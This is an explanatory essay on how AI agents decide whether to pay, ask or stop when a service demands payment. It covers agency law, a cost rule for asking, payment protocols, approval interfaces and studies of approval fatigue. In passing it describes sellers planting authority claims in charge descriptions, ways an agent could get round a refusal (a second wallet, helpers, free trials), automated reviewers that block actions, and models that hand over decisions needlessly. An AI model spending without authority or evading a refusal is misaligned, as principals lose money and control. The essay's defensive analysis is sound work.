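The simplest rule is that a principal who puts money in an agent's wallet has agreed to let the agent spend it, since there is little other reason to give an agent a wallet. The principal chose the amount and knew that the agent would work unsupervised. The principal can lose no more than the balance, and can put in less for tighter control. In the Restatement's terms, funding the wallet is a manifestation of assent, much like handing an assistant a prepaid card.

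The older of two guides from Base, which tells readers to answer a 402 by paying, comes close to this view. Its description of the payment step ends with "No human approval needed", and it says that any agent with a funded wallet can pay for any x402 service without an existing account or relationship. This describes the technology accurately, but the guide has no step between the price and the payment in which anyone considers whether the agent should pay.

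Some of the guide's sample prompts give permission to spend. In one, the user asks for the current price of a cryptocurrency "from a paid data source", and so has plainly agreed to pay something. In another, the user asks the agent to find a weather service and get the forecast for New York. The guide treats both prompts the same way, although someone who wants a weather forecast could easily assume it is free.

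Base's later guide, *Call a Paid Service*, adds limits. The developer wraps the agent's web client in software that checks the network, the token, the price of the request and the session total before it signs anything. For real money, the guide recommends a cap on total spending that holds "durably across processes", so that restarting the agent or running several copies doesn't reset the count. A client built this way may refuse a payment even when its wallet could cover it. Below the caps it still pays automatically, so Base has only qualified the older view.

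The later guide warns that the wrapper "automates payment negotiation, not trust", and tells developers to keep the wallet's policy independent of instructions from the service. The law of agency likewise requires authority to come from the principal, so a seller can't create it by writing "pre-approved for research agents" in the description of a charge.

On the simple version of this rule, an agent with $50 in its wallet may pay for both the $0.40 lookup and the $40 subscription. With caps of $1 per request and $5 per session, it could buy twelve lookups for $4.80 but would have to refuse the subscription. That result is sensible, but the caps don't depend on whether a purchase is related to the report, so they would also allow twelve lookups on an unrelated subject.

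The main problem with the rule is that money in the wallet doesn't show that the principal approved spending it on this task. A principal who funded the wallet last month so that the agent could book trains has not necessarily agreed to other purchases. In a company, the finance department may have funded the wallet, and the employee who asks for the report may not know it exists. If the client library pays by default, perhaps nobody chose automatic payment.

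### Stated permission for each kind of purchase

A much stricter rule would let the agent pay only if the principal has named that kind of purchase, for example by saying "you can buy data lookups". The best argument for it is that a model may misjudge what the principal wants, and a dishonest seller may try to influence that judgment. To an agent with a half-finished report, a purchase that fills the gap will tend to look reasonable. The agent will find it harder to justify paying if the purchase has to fit a category the principal has stated. The principal only has to add one sentence at the start, and anyone who later questions the payment can see what the principal allowed.

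The law has a similar requirement when an agent's loyalty is in doubt. Section 8.02 forbids agents to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions. Under section 8.06, the principal can consent, but only after the agent discloses the relevant facts, and only to a specific act or a specified type of act. If the company that supplies an AI agent earned a commission on each purchase, the principal would have good reason to want the same protection.

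For ordinary errands, though, the law doesn't require this much. Open Casebook gives the example of someone who has agreed to repair a car's brakes. They obviously don't need express permission to turn a socket counterclockwise, and a principal who had to list every such step might as well do the repair. Delegating to an agent would make as little sense if it needed advance permission for a word count costing a ninth of a cent.

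Even if the principal names a category of permitted spending, the agent still has to use judgement. "Data lookups" might or might not include market-share estimates, and without a stated amount, the permission would cover a lookup that costs $400. The principal would have to state a price as well as a category, and the permission would then be more or less a spending limit.

Under this rule, the agent with the competitor report may make neither payment. If the principal had said that the agent could buy data, it could make the $0.40 payment. The subscription also provides data, but it commits the principal to future payments, so the agent should treat it as a different kind of purchase.

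### Small incidental costs

The remaining rule is that a task carries permission only for small costs incidental to it. This is close to section 2.02, with the word "small" added. People can give short instructions because they rely on others to understand them this way. For example, an assistant understands that they may pay for parking but not buy a printer. Unlike a flat cap, the rule also depends on the task. A $12 courier fee is incidental to sending a parcel but would be odd for a competitor report.

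Its weakness is that "incidental" can be read too broadly. A package can't cross the country without fuel, but pricing figures would only improve a competitor report that the agent could write without them. If improving the result is enough to make a purchase incidental, almost any purchase on the subject qualifies. It may help to ask whether the principal would see the cost as part of the job they requested or as the price of a better job. The figures are part of the job if the principal specifically asked for a price comparison, but closer to an upgrade if they asked for a general overview.

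"Small" has to apply to the total spent on the task, including payments by any helpers. Otherwise, a hundred lookups could each qualify as small even if their total was large. The rule gives no figure, and a freelancer and a bank would choose very different limits.

Even so, this seems the best of the three rules when the principal has left no instructions. The agent treats the wallet, the price and past dealings as evidence of what the principal wants, without treating any one of them as decisive. Principals can also set spending caps and named categories, which are most useful where a wrong inference would be expensive.

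The $0.40 purchase is then a close case. If the principal set up the wallet for research and has shown no preference for free sources, the agent has reasonable grounds to think it may buy the figures. If the agent doesn't know where the money came from and this principal has never paid for data before, those grounds are weak, because people still expect web research to be free. The $40 subscription clearly needs the principal's approval, like the shop's delivery membership, even if it would save money in the long run. It may renew after the report is finished, and it binds the principal to terms they haven't seen.

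## Choosing between paying, asking and stopping

When an agent meets a payment demand, it has to judge whether the purchase would help with the task and whether it has permission to pay. *Machine Payments for AI Agents*, a guide from AIsa, a company that bills for AI models and APIs by usage, advises developers to have the agent make these two decisions separately. The agent first picks a service that could do the job and estimates the cost, then compares that cost with the principal's policy.

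### A procedure for payment demands

An agent can work through a demand in this order:

1. Does it have authority for this kind of purchase, either stated by the principal or reasonably inferred from the task?
2. Do the amount, recipient and purpose fit that authority? The checks that MPP requires of clients help with the amount and recipient, but not with the purpose.
3. Does the running total fit, including what any helpers have spent and what the rest of the task will probably cost?
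4. Is there a free alternative that is good enough?
5. If the agent may pay and has found no such alternative, is the risk of a mistake large enough to justify asking anyway?

If the principal has forbidden the purchase, the agent stops. If it can't tell whether it has authority, or the price or total exceeds what the principal allowed, it asks. A good free source would make asking unnecessary, so a short search is worthwhile first. The agent pays only if the purchase is within its authority and the risk is too small to justify asking.

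Suppose the principal who requested the competitor report set up the wallet for research. The $0.40 lookup is then a permitted kind of purchase at a normal price, and the agent has spent nothing else. The free alternative, the rival's own website, isn't good enough because it lists prices for only two of the rival's five products. The agent still has to consider the risk of the lookup. The $40 subscription fails at the first step, so the agent has to ask the principal.

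An explicit instruction to ask overrides the agent's own view of the risk. Choo describes a server that sells work done by people and accepts orders from agents. It first checks whether the order meets any condition the principal has set for consulting a human again. If so, the order waits for fresh approval, even when the price is well within budget.

### When to ask about a permitted purchase

An agent with authority to buy something may still do better to check first. A simple rule is to ask when

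p × L > c

where p is the chance that the principal would object, L is the loss if they do, and c is the cost of interrupting them. As an illustration, suppose that p is 10% and a question takes a dollar's worth of the principal's time. The break-even price is then $10, because 10% of $10 is $1.

| Purchase (illustrative figures) | L | p × L | Result when c = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $0.40 lookup | $0.40 | $0.04 | Pay |
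| Twenty-five lookups | $10 | $1.00 | Break-even |
| Fifty lookups | $20 | $2.00 | Ask |
| $40 subscription, first payment only | $40 | $4.00 | Ask |

At the break-even point, both choices have the same expected cost. *CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar calculation to robots and settles ties in favour of asking.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program from the late 1990s that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing; if it was in the middle, it asked; and if it was high, it went ahead. Users could also set the two thresholds directly. A principal can do the same by telling an agent to ask about any payment over $10, so that neither of them has to estimate a probability.

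#### Using the expected total

Each of the fifty lookups passes the test on its own, since p × L is only four cents. An agent that tested them one at a time would spend $20 without asking, even though asking once at the start would have been worthwhile. The agent should estimate how many lookups the task needs and apply the rule to the total.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) reports the same problem with suggestions. Its assistant used Horvitz's method to decide when to interrupt, but it still made too many suggestions because the method treats each action as independent. The developers had to add a limit of one suggestion per minute.

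It is also better to ask early. After thirty of the fifty lookups, asking could save at most the remaining $8. At p = 10%, that is worth $0.80, less than the dollar it costs to ask. An agent that considered only future spending could therefore start without asking and later conclude that asking was no longer worthwhile. The $12 already spent still counts towards any limit on the task, even though asking can't recover it.

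Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when to ask users for confirmation during tasks with many steps. They chose these points by estimating how long it would take to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work. Compared with confirming only at the end, this cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Their model minimises time, not money, but a late check also costs more money when work has to be redone.

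#### What counts as a loss

The price is often a reasonable first estimate of L, but the loss can be larger. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) derives a similar rule for voice assistants, in which the loss from a wrong action is the harm it does plus the benefit that asking would have secured. If an agent buys US price data for a principal who wanted European data, and no one notices until the report has gone to a client, the principal loses more than the forty-cent price.

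Questions also vary in how much they demand of the principal. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask and scores how demanding and how well justified each one is. By that standard, asking "May I spend up to $20 on pricing data?" demands much less of the principal than fifty separate requests, which would also encourage them to approve without reading. Using up its allowance of questions does not give an agent any more authority to pay.

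### Why the calculation cannot create authority

Suppose the principal has said, "Don't buy any data." The chance that they would object to a $0.40 lookup is close to 100%, so p × L is about $0.40. That is still less than the dollar it costs to ask, so an agent relying on the calculation alone would pay. An agent can use the rule to determine whether a question is worth asking, but not whether it has permission to pay.

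Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, build this distinction into their mathematics. A ledger records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. The agent first rules out every action that the ledger doesn't permit, then chooses the most valuable of the rest, so even a large benefit can't justify an action it has ruled out. If the agent doesn't know whether it has authority, it can't act, but it can still ask for permission.

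Tang and colleagues are stricter than the law of agency, because they require verified permission and don't let the agent infer it from behaviour. The agent would have to ask about the $0.40 lookup unless the principal had already approved that sort of purchase. This protects the principal from an agent that is too confident about their wishes, but under the same rule a driver would have to ask before buying petrol. A principal could avoid most of these questions by recording a small allowance for incidental costs at the start.

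*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar structure, in which a small model reviews an agent's actions before they happen and can let an action go ahead, ask a human or refuse. The business that deploys the model can adjust how readily it asks, but the adjustment can't override a refusal. The refusals depend on the model's judgement and are mainly meant to stop harmful actions, so a written record of what the principal allowed is a firmer basis for payment decisions.

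### Where the rule fails

#### Unknown chances of objection

The hardest number to estimate is p. An agent learns little about p from purchases it makes without asking, because a principal can't object to a charge they never see. The principal's answers are better evidence, but the agent mostly asks about doubtful purchases.

An agent often doesn't need to estimate p for small purchases. If L is less than c, asking isn't worthwhile at any value of p, so an agent with authority to buy the $0.40 lookup can simply pay. For a permitted one-off purchase of $40, a 2.5% chance of objection gives an expected loss of $1, which equals c. The agent would therefore have to be at least 97.5% sure that the principal would agree before paying without asking, and few agents will have good grounds for that much confidence.

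In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested whether language models follow this kind of rule. They gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan or remove a comment, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a human. To compare the models, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each would hand over half of its decisions.

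That point varied widely between models. It was 53% accuracy for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same developer. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which means they tended to pass decisions on even when the prediction was almost certainly right. Neither model size nor family predicted the result. On a separate measure of how accurate they thought they were, models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. An instruction such as "ask if you're unsure" could therefore lead to very different spending depending on the model.

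Telling the models how bad a mistake was compared with asking helped, especially when they also had room to reason. With both, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. Another model applied the rule almost perfectly after training on worked examples. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, however, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. It then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time in cases where a mistake was four times as bad as asking.

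None of these tests involved buying anything, and the models are no longer the latest, but the results still suggest that estimating p is harder than the multiplication. Ordinary software can do the multiplication, and the principal's past answers are a better source for p than a number the model produces on the spot. If there are no past answers, a fixed threshold set by the principal is more reliable than a made-up probability.

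#### Losses that cannot be undone

A refund reduces L, but many stablecoin transfers are final unless the seller chooses to return the money. When a payment can't be reversed, it makes sense to count the full price as the loss, and to ask first if losing that amount would really hurt the principal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is stricter and puts purchases among the irreversible actions that always warrant approval. Taken literally, that would mean asking even about a word count that costs a ninth of a cent, which is hard to justify.

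The calculation handles rare, large losses poorly. A 0.1% chance of losing $900 has an expected cost of $0.90, so the agent would pay without asking, but a principal with only $1,000 in the bank might reasonably want to be asked. Tang and colleagues separately exclude actions whose chance of severe harm exceeds a set level, whatever their average benefit. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that policy, not the model's reading of a request, determine which actions count as high impact.

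#### Charges that repeat

The subscription calculation counted only the first $40 payment. If the subscription renews monthly and nobody notices for six months, the loss is $240 and p × L rises to $24. An agent that knows the renewal terms should count every payment the principal might make before cancelling. If it doesn't know them, it can't calculate L and should ask.

#### Many agents with the same mistake

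Agents built on the same model tend to misread the same things. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each considers a $0.40 lookup with a 10% chance that the company would object. Each agent calculates an expected loss of four cents and pays. If the objections are independent, about 1,000 of the purchases are unwanted and the company loses $400. But if every agent has misunderstood the same policy, all 10,000 are unwanted and it loses $4,000.

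One question could have settled the matter for the whole group, for which p × L is $400, far more than the $1 it costs to ask. A company with many agents therefore needs to apply the rule to their combined spending, which no single agent can see.

### When the first payment may have gone through

After a timeout or server error, an agent may not know whether it has already paid, and trying again could charge the principal twice. Cash App therefore requires any program creating a payment to include an idempotency key, a label that marks a retry as a repeat.

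The agent should create and save the idempotency key before it first tries to pay, and send the same key with every retry of that purchase. If it creates a new key each time, the server will treat each attempt as a new order. Keys also expire. http.dev's *idempotency key* notes that Stripe deletes them after 24 hours, so an agent that resumes work two days later can't rely on an old one.

Choo's draft covers the more expensive case in which a payment starts work by a person, such as an expert review. The server links each key to at most one task and rejects the key if it arrives with a different request. A client that retries without the same key can create a second task and pay for it. Reusing the key prevents a second task but doesn't guarantee a single charge, because the money moves through a separate payment system. Preventing a double charge depends on the payment method, and the principal's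 budget in Choo's model doesn't limit duplicate charges.

The payment protocol can help prevent an agent from paying twice. The MPP draft at the IETF requires each proof of payment to work only once, and if two requests arrive together with the same proof, the server must not collect twice. An x402 authorization also works only once, so an agent that is unsure whether its payment went through should resend the original authorization instead of signing another. If the authorization expires and the blockchain shows no transfer, the agent can safely sign a new one.

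Software that automatically retries failed requests can undo these precautions. Ambient's *Restart-safe x402 subscriptions in TypeScript* tells developers to save the exact authorization before sending it and not to let general-purpose retry code repeat a paid request. Without the saved copy, an agent that crashed after paying would restart with no record of the payment.

If the outcome is still unclear, *Designing for Doubt* recommends making one limited check, then handing over to a human if that doesn't settle it. The agent could look up the transaction or ask the server for the order's status. It should not buy the item again just because the check failed. A confirmed payment doesn't prove that the purchase worked, so the agent also needs to check that it received the data.

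Until the agent knows whether a payment went through, it should count the money as spent. If it has a $20 budget and may have made a $5 payment, it has $15 left. Choo's draft is stricter and doesn't restore the budget even after a refund, so spending more requires a new or amended permission. If ten helpers check the total at the same moment, they could all find the same $3 unspent and use it. To keep them from jointly exceeding the limit, the server in Choo's draft records the spending in the same step that accepts the order.

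### After a refusal, or when nobody answers

If the principal refuses a purchase, the agent should carry on with the parts of the task that don't need it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, still counts an agent as properly restrained if it declines the risky part of a task but finishes the safe parts. An agent that tries the risky action and fails only because something blocked it gets no credit. By that standard, an agent hasn't shown restraint if it tried to pay and failed only because the wallet was empty.

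*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a research agent that asks its user for access to a tool. If the user doesn't provide it, the agent changes the analysis so that it doesn't need the tool. It also ignores articles it can't open, which is reasonable only if it tells the user. In the competitor report, a useful note would be "Prices for three products are missing. The data service sells them for $0.40."

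The agent should also treat the refusal as applying to the item, not just to one way of paying for it. It shouldn't try a second wallet, have a helper buy the figures, start a free trial that turns into a subscription, or look for a way around the paywall. It can still use a legitimate free source, because the principal refused only to spend money. If it later finds the figures at half the price, it can mention this in the final report, but it shouldn't keep asking. It should tell any helpers about the refusal, since they may meet the same payment demand.

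A principal who doesn't reply hasn't given permission. In Choo's model, an order that needs human approval can't proceed without it, and the server cancels the order if its deadline passes before any money has moved. An agent working at midnight can likewise save the request, finish the work that needs no payment and leave the purchase for the morning.

Waiting for an answer can do harm, though. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) criticises Horvitz's model for ignoring the possibility that no timely answer comes, and shows that the best strategy changes with how harmful the delay is. If an agent already has authority for $20 of lookups and wants to ask only as a precaution, it can include the delay in c. It might reasonably pay without asking if waiting would make a report due at 9 a.m. useless. A deadline doesn't give an agent permission to spend, so an agent without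 authority should deliver what it has on time, with the missing figures and their price clearly marked.

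## How to put a payment request to the human

An agent that decides to ask the human about a payment needs a way to send the question and wait for the answer. Current systems differ most in what stops the agent from paying without an answer.

### How deployed systems ask

#### MetaMask's inspect and confirm

MetaMask, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, gives agents a script for x402 payments, described in *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)*. The agent first runs an "inspect" command, which reads the seller's offer without spending anything and prints the asset, amount, network, recipient and web address of the resource. The amount is in ordinary units, so the model doesn't have to count decimal places. The agent shows these details to the user and, once the user approves, runs a "pay" command with the flag `--confirm`.

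The script requires the flag, but the agent types it itself. MetaMask mentions no check in the script that a person has agreed, so an agent that mistook "looks useful" for approval could go ahead and pay. The pay command also takes the web address, not the price the user saw, and the script stores nothing between commands. If the seller raised the price after the user saw it, the agent could apparently pay an amount nobody had approved. Developers who use the script should therefore add a step before payment that compares the current price with the one the user approved.

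#### Cloudflare's callback

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, handles the approval question in ordinary code. In its *Pay from Agents SDK*, the developer passes a confirmation callback with each call to a paid tool. The callback receives the payment terms and returns true or false. Unless the developer has the callback consult the model, the model can't approve a payment by misreading a reply, because it has no approval flag to set.

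However, the sample code leaves the function empty except for a comment, "Your human-in-the-loop confirmation flow...", so each developer decides what the person sees and how long to wait for an answer. If the developer sets the callback to `null`, the agent pays automatically. The function can only return true or false, so the payment software can't distinguish a refusal from an unanswered request. The developer would have to record the difference separately.

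#### Stripe's spend requests

In April 2026, Stripe opened Link, its consumer wallet for storing cards and bank accounts, to agents. Hill explained in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the agent receives a one-time card number or payment token only after the customer approves that specific purchase, and never gets the customer's real card details.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* sets out the current procedure:

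1. The agent creates a spend request with the amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters. For a card purchase, it also gives the seller's name and web address.
2. The customer reads the request on Link's website or in its app, and approves or declines it.
3. The agent keeps checking the status of the request until it changes.
4. If the customer has approved, the agent retrieves the card number or token and pays the seller.

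This is a stronger safeguard than a flag because an agent that skipped the question would have no card to use. It still depends on the customer receiving accurate information. The agent writes the explanation, and requiring a longer one doesn't make it accurate. For card purchases, the agent also supplies the seller's name, so a deceived agent could pass on a false one. For payment tokens, Link identifies the seller itself.

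If the final price is higher than the approved one, for example because a shop adds shipping late in the checkout, the agent has to submit the new total and the customer has to approve it. Stripe also advises hosted agents to write card numbers to a protected file, because anything printed on the screen can end up in the model's transcript.

At the launch, Hill said every request needed a person's review, but Stripe planned to let people set limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. In September 2026, Stripe announced that Muse, Meta's personal agent, would use Link and ask users to approve each transaction total in the chat. Link now lets users approve either each purchase or a budget, according to its *Give your agent a wallet you control*. Stripe's developer overview, *Link Agent Wallet*, still describes approval of a specific purchase, so the budget option may not yet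 be available to every agent.

### Sending the person to a separate page

When a tool needs something from the user, MCP's elicitation feature lets the server send a question through the client, the program that runs the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 version, defines two modes. In form mode, the client shows the user fields to fill in and returns the answers to the server. In URL mode, the client sends the user to a web page, and whatever the user enters there goes directly to the site.

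Servers must not use form mode to request passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. If the market-share service sold its subscription through an MCP tool, the exchange would go like this:

1. The agent calls the tool, and the server replies that it needs input. The reply contains a message and a web address.
2. The client shows the user which server is asking and the full address, and gets consent before it opens the page.
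3. The client opens the page in a way that prevents both itself and the model from reading what the user types.
4. The user reads the terms and enters a card number, or closes the page.
5. The client repeats the original tool call. The server returns the result if the user has paid, or replies again that it needs input.

The client can report three answers: accept, decline or cancel. Cancel means the user dismissed the question without choosing. In URL mode, accept means only that the user agreed to open the page, so an agent would be wrong to tell its principal "payment approved" at this point.

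The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol introduced URL mode and let a server notify the client when the user had finished. The July version dropped that notice, and a client now learns the outcome by retrying its request, according to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for agents, adopted the same two modes in July but kept an optional completion notice (*elicitation stabilized*, 2026).

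URL mode keeps the card number away from the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the user will see the price or payee before opening the link. The specification requires a message explaining why the interaction is needed, but has no separate field for an amount or a payee. A server could write "Please complete setup to continue" and reveal a $40 price only on its own page. The client can add anything it knows about the price before the user opens that page.

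The older version used the error code -32042 to mean that the user must first visit a page. MPP uses the same code for a payment demand over MCP, so a client that supports both has to read the contents of the error to tell the two apart.

### When the merchant wants a human

A shop may insist on a human even if the principal is happy to let the agent finish. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for checkouts between shops and shopping agents, has a status for this, "requires_escalation". UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives two reasons for it:

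| Signal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| requires_buyer_input | The order is incomplete, and the shop can't collect the missing information through its programming interface | Choosing a delivery window |
| requires_buyer_review | The order is complete, but the shop's policy or the law requires the buyer to authorise it | An order over $500 |

In both cases the agent gives the buyer a link to the shop's own checkout. It should first fix any errors it can, such as a badly formatted phone number. UCP's *Schema Reference* requires the link whenever a shop escalates, and sets checkouts to expire after six hours unless the shop chooses another time. Shopify lets an app open the linked checkout in the app's own window. UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026) already included this status in a January release.

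When an agent asks a human to approve a purchase, it should mention that they may have to confirm it again on the shop's website, even after approving it. *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a post on Shopify's community forum, describes a checkout that required this kind of confirmation. Shopify's software accepted the items, totals, delivery and buyer details the developer had filled in, but would not complete the order through the API until the buyer reviewed it on the shop's website.

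In UCP, the status "ready_for_complete" means that the shop has everything it needs. It isn't evidence that the principal has agreed. But UCP requires the user to finalise a checkout personally in a trusted interface unless the shop and the agent's platform both support signed mandates.

### What a good request contains

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a request matter. They had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions proposed by an agent in email, cloud documents and procurement. Half of the actions broke the user's stated restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four interfaces:

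| What the person saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better, the final step, also seemed to help, but the sample was too small to rule out that it made no difference. Better requests took about twice as long to read as the short description. At $60 an hour, 33 seconds of the principal's time costs 55 cents.

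Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original restriction word for word, and taking the details of the action from a trusted record instead of the agent's paraphrase. Every claim should link to its evidence, and the request should show gaps in that evidence as gaps. Applied to payments, this suggests the following contents:

| Part of the request | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
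| Price, currency and, for blockchain payments, the network | The decoded terms that the wallet will sign |
| Payee | The same terms, with a business name only if the wallet or payment provider has verified it |
| Expiry | The same terms |
| One-off or recurring | MPP's intent field, or the seller's contract |
| Refundable or final | The rules of the payment method and the seller's policy |
| Total spent on the task so far | The wallet's own records, including payments by helpers |
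| The principal's instruction | The original message, word for word |
| What the purchase includes | The request the agent sent, plus the seller's description in quotation marks |
| Why the task needs it, free alternatives, and what happens on refusal | The model, with a label that identifies this as the agent's view |

Software should copy the price, currency, network, payee and expiry into the request from the terms to be signed, without passing them through the model. If the seller's description gives a different price, the request should show the discrepancy, since the human would probably want to avoid that seller.

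The payee is harder to present than the price because a wallet address such as 0x1111…1111 means nothing to most people. The request is more useful if it also shows the domain the agent contacted and whether the paying wallet has paid that address before, but it should not imply that the domain proves who owns the address.

The list includes refunds because a person may accept a doubtful purchase if they can reverse it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners gave similar reasons for wanting permission prompts to show whether an action is recoverable.

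#### A request for the $40 subscription

Suppose the market-share service sends an MPP demand for a monthly subscription, and the agent has already bought one $0.40 lookup with permission. Its request could read:

> Start a subscription to Northfield Data for US$40.00 a month?
>
> Charges: $40.00 today, then $40.00 on the 5th of each month until you cancel ($480 a year). The seller's terms allow no refunds.
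>
> Paid to: acct_123, through northfield.example, from the company's research wallet. This wallet has never paid this account before.
>
> Your instruction: "Write a report on our competitors." You set no budget.
>
> Seller's description: "Market-share estimates for 400 software companies."
>
> Agent's reason: The draft has no market-share figures for your three main rivals.
>
> Free alternative: All three rivals publish their revenue. The agent could use it to make rough estimates.
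>
> Spent on this report: $0.40 so far, $40.40 with this payment.
>
> Offer expires: 6:00 p.m. today.
>
> If you decline or don't reply, the agent will finish the report without these figures and note that they are missing.
>
> Buttons: Approve $40.00 a month / Decline / Decide later

The approval button repeats the price and the word "month", because some people will read nothing else. The request describes the purchase without recommending it. The agent's reason comes after the charges, so that people see the renewal before they read a persuasive argument.

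If the seller has only a sign-up page, there are no terms for a wallet to sign, so the agent has to copy the price from the page and should say so in the request. A one-time card limited to $40 would protect the principal from a higher first charge. It would probably block the renewals too, but it wouldn't cancel the contract, so the principal might still owe the money.

A request this long would be far too much for the $0.40 lookup. The agent can state the price, seller, purpose and running total in one sentence and link to the rest.

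### When the answer comes late or from someone else

#### Offers that expire

The time a person has to answer varies widely by system. The x402 terms in Gonzalez and Bethapudi's trace lasted sixty seconds, a Link customer has thirty minutes, and a UCP checkout lasts six hours by default. When the window is short, the agent should get approval before the wallet signs anything, then request fresh terms. If the new terms are worse for the principal than the approved ones, the agent should ask again.

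MetaMask warns that the authorization can expire before a slow two-factor approval is complete, and tells users to run the pay command again if that happens. It also warns that each run authorizes a new debit, so the agent must first check that the earlier payment did not go through.

Software can also stop checking for an answer too early. Stripe's command-line tool stops after ten minutes by default, although the customer has thirty minutes to respond. If the customer approves in the fifteenth minute, the agent may already have reported that nobody replied. Stripe notes the mismatch in its documentation, and a developer can fix it by setting a longer timeout.

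#### Absent users

Stripe's system records a refusal as "denied" and a missed deadline as "expired". After a refusal, the agent should tell the customer rather than simply retry. After a missed deadline, it may create a new request if the customer still wants the purchase, but an absent customer can't confirm that. If the agent renewed its request every thirty minutes through an eight-hour night, the customer would find sixteen requests in the morning. It would be better to wait and ask once more when the customer returns.

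Some agents run where nobody can see a question. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an automated reviewer that can block risky actions. Claude Code normally turns to the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. When it runs without an interface, it ends the process instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An agent that can't ask about a payment only needs to skip the purchase, not end the whole process.

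#### Shared accounts

A payment page can reach the wrong person. The Model Context Protocol describes an attack in which Alice starts a request and gets Bob to open her link. Bob thinks he is connecting his own account, but the server attaches his access to Alice's. If the link opened a payment page, Bob could pay for Alice's subscription. The specification therefore requires the server to verify that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent made the request, for example by checking who is logged in.

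That check doesn't help when several people share a login. The server records the same account whether the budget holder or a teenager in the household presses "approve". Link has a related problem, because each agent's access token represents one customer. If an employee uses an agent connected to a manager's wallet, the manager presumably gets a request to pay for a report they know nothing about. In a company, the request should name the person who assigned the task and go to someone allowed to spend from that budget. Separate logins are the simplest way to record who answered.

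### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The largest published figures come from Anthropic and concern programming. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

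Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published these results to justify making its automated reviewer the default. People may look harder at a $40 charge than at a line of code, which many find hard to read. The decline over a session is still a reason to worry about an agent that asks for approval fifty times.

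Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, included purchases. In this study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided on every action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer had passed on to them, and a third set standing rules beforehand. The figures below are the shares of people who approved two unrequested purchases when asked:

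| Purchase | Asked about every action | Automated review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |

The people who saw the most prompts approved the least, which fatigue alone doesn't explain. They saw 18 prompts each, against about 10 or 11 in the other groups. Perhaps people trust a request more when they believe a filter has already removed the bad ones, but Yan compared whole designs and couldn't isolate the cause. The sessions were too short to show what happens after fifty prompts. Nobody spent real money, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with standing rules.

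Fatigue also makes past approvals less informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that practitioners who approve repeatedly may do so out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An agent that uses past answers to estimate how likely the human is to object should therefore give little weight to a run of approvals that each took a second.

#### What inattention does to the decision rule

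The rule p × L > c assumes that a principal who would object will notice the problem when asked. If they notice only a share d of such cases, asking is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c

In the earlier example, with p at 10% and c at $1, the break-even price was $10. If d is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the break-even price rises to about $74. If d is 5%, it is $200. These rates come from dangerous commands, not prices, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. They apply only to questions the agent asks as a precaution. An agent without authority to spend has to ask however tired its principal is, and should make the request easier to judge.

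### Asking fewer questions

The simplest way for the agent to ask fewer questions is to set a threshold below which it pays without asking, along with a spending cap. In Yan's study, 31 of 35 participants set their rule for spending to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", which suggests that people are reluctant to decide in advance. But the rules had no amounts, and someone who wouldn't allow all spending might well allow any payment under a dollar, so the study doesn't show that people would reject thresholds.

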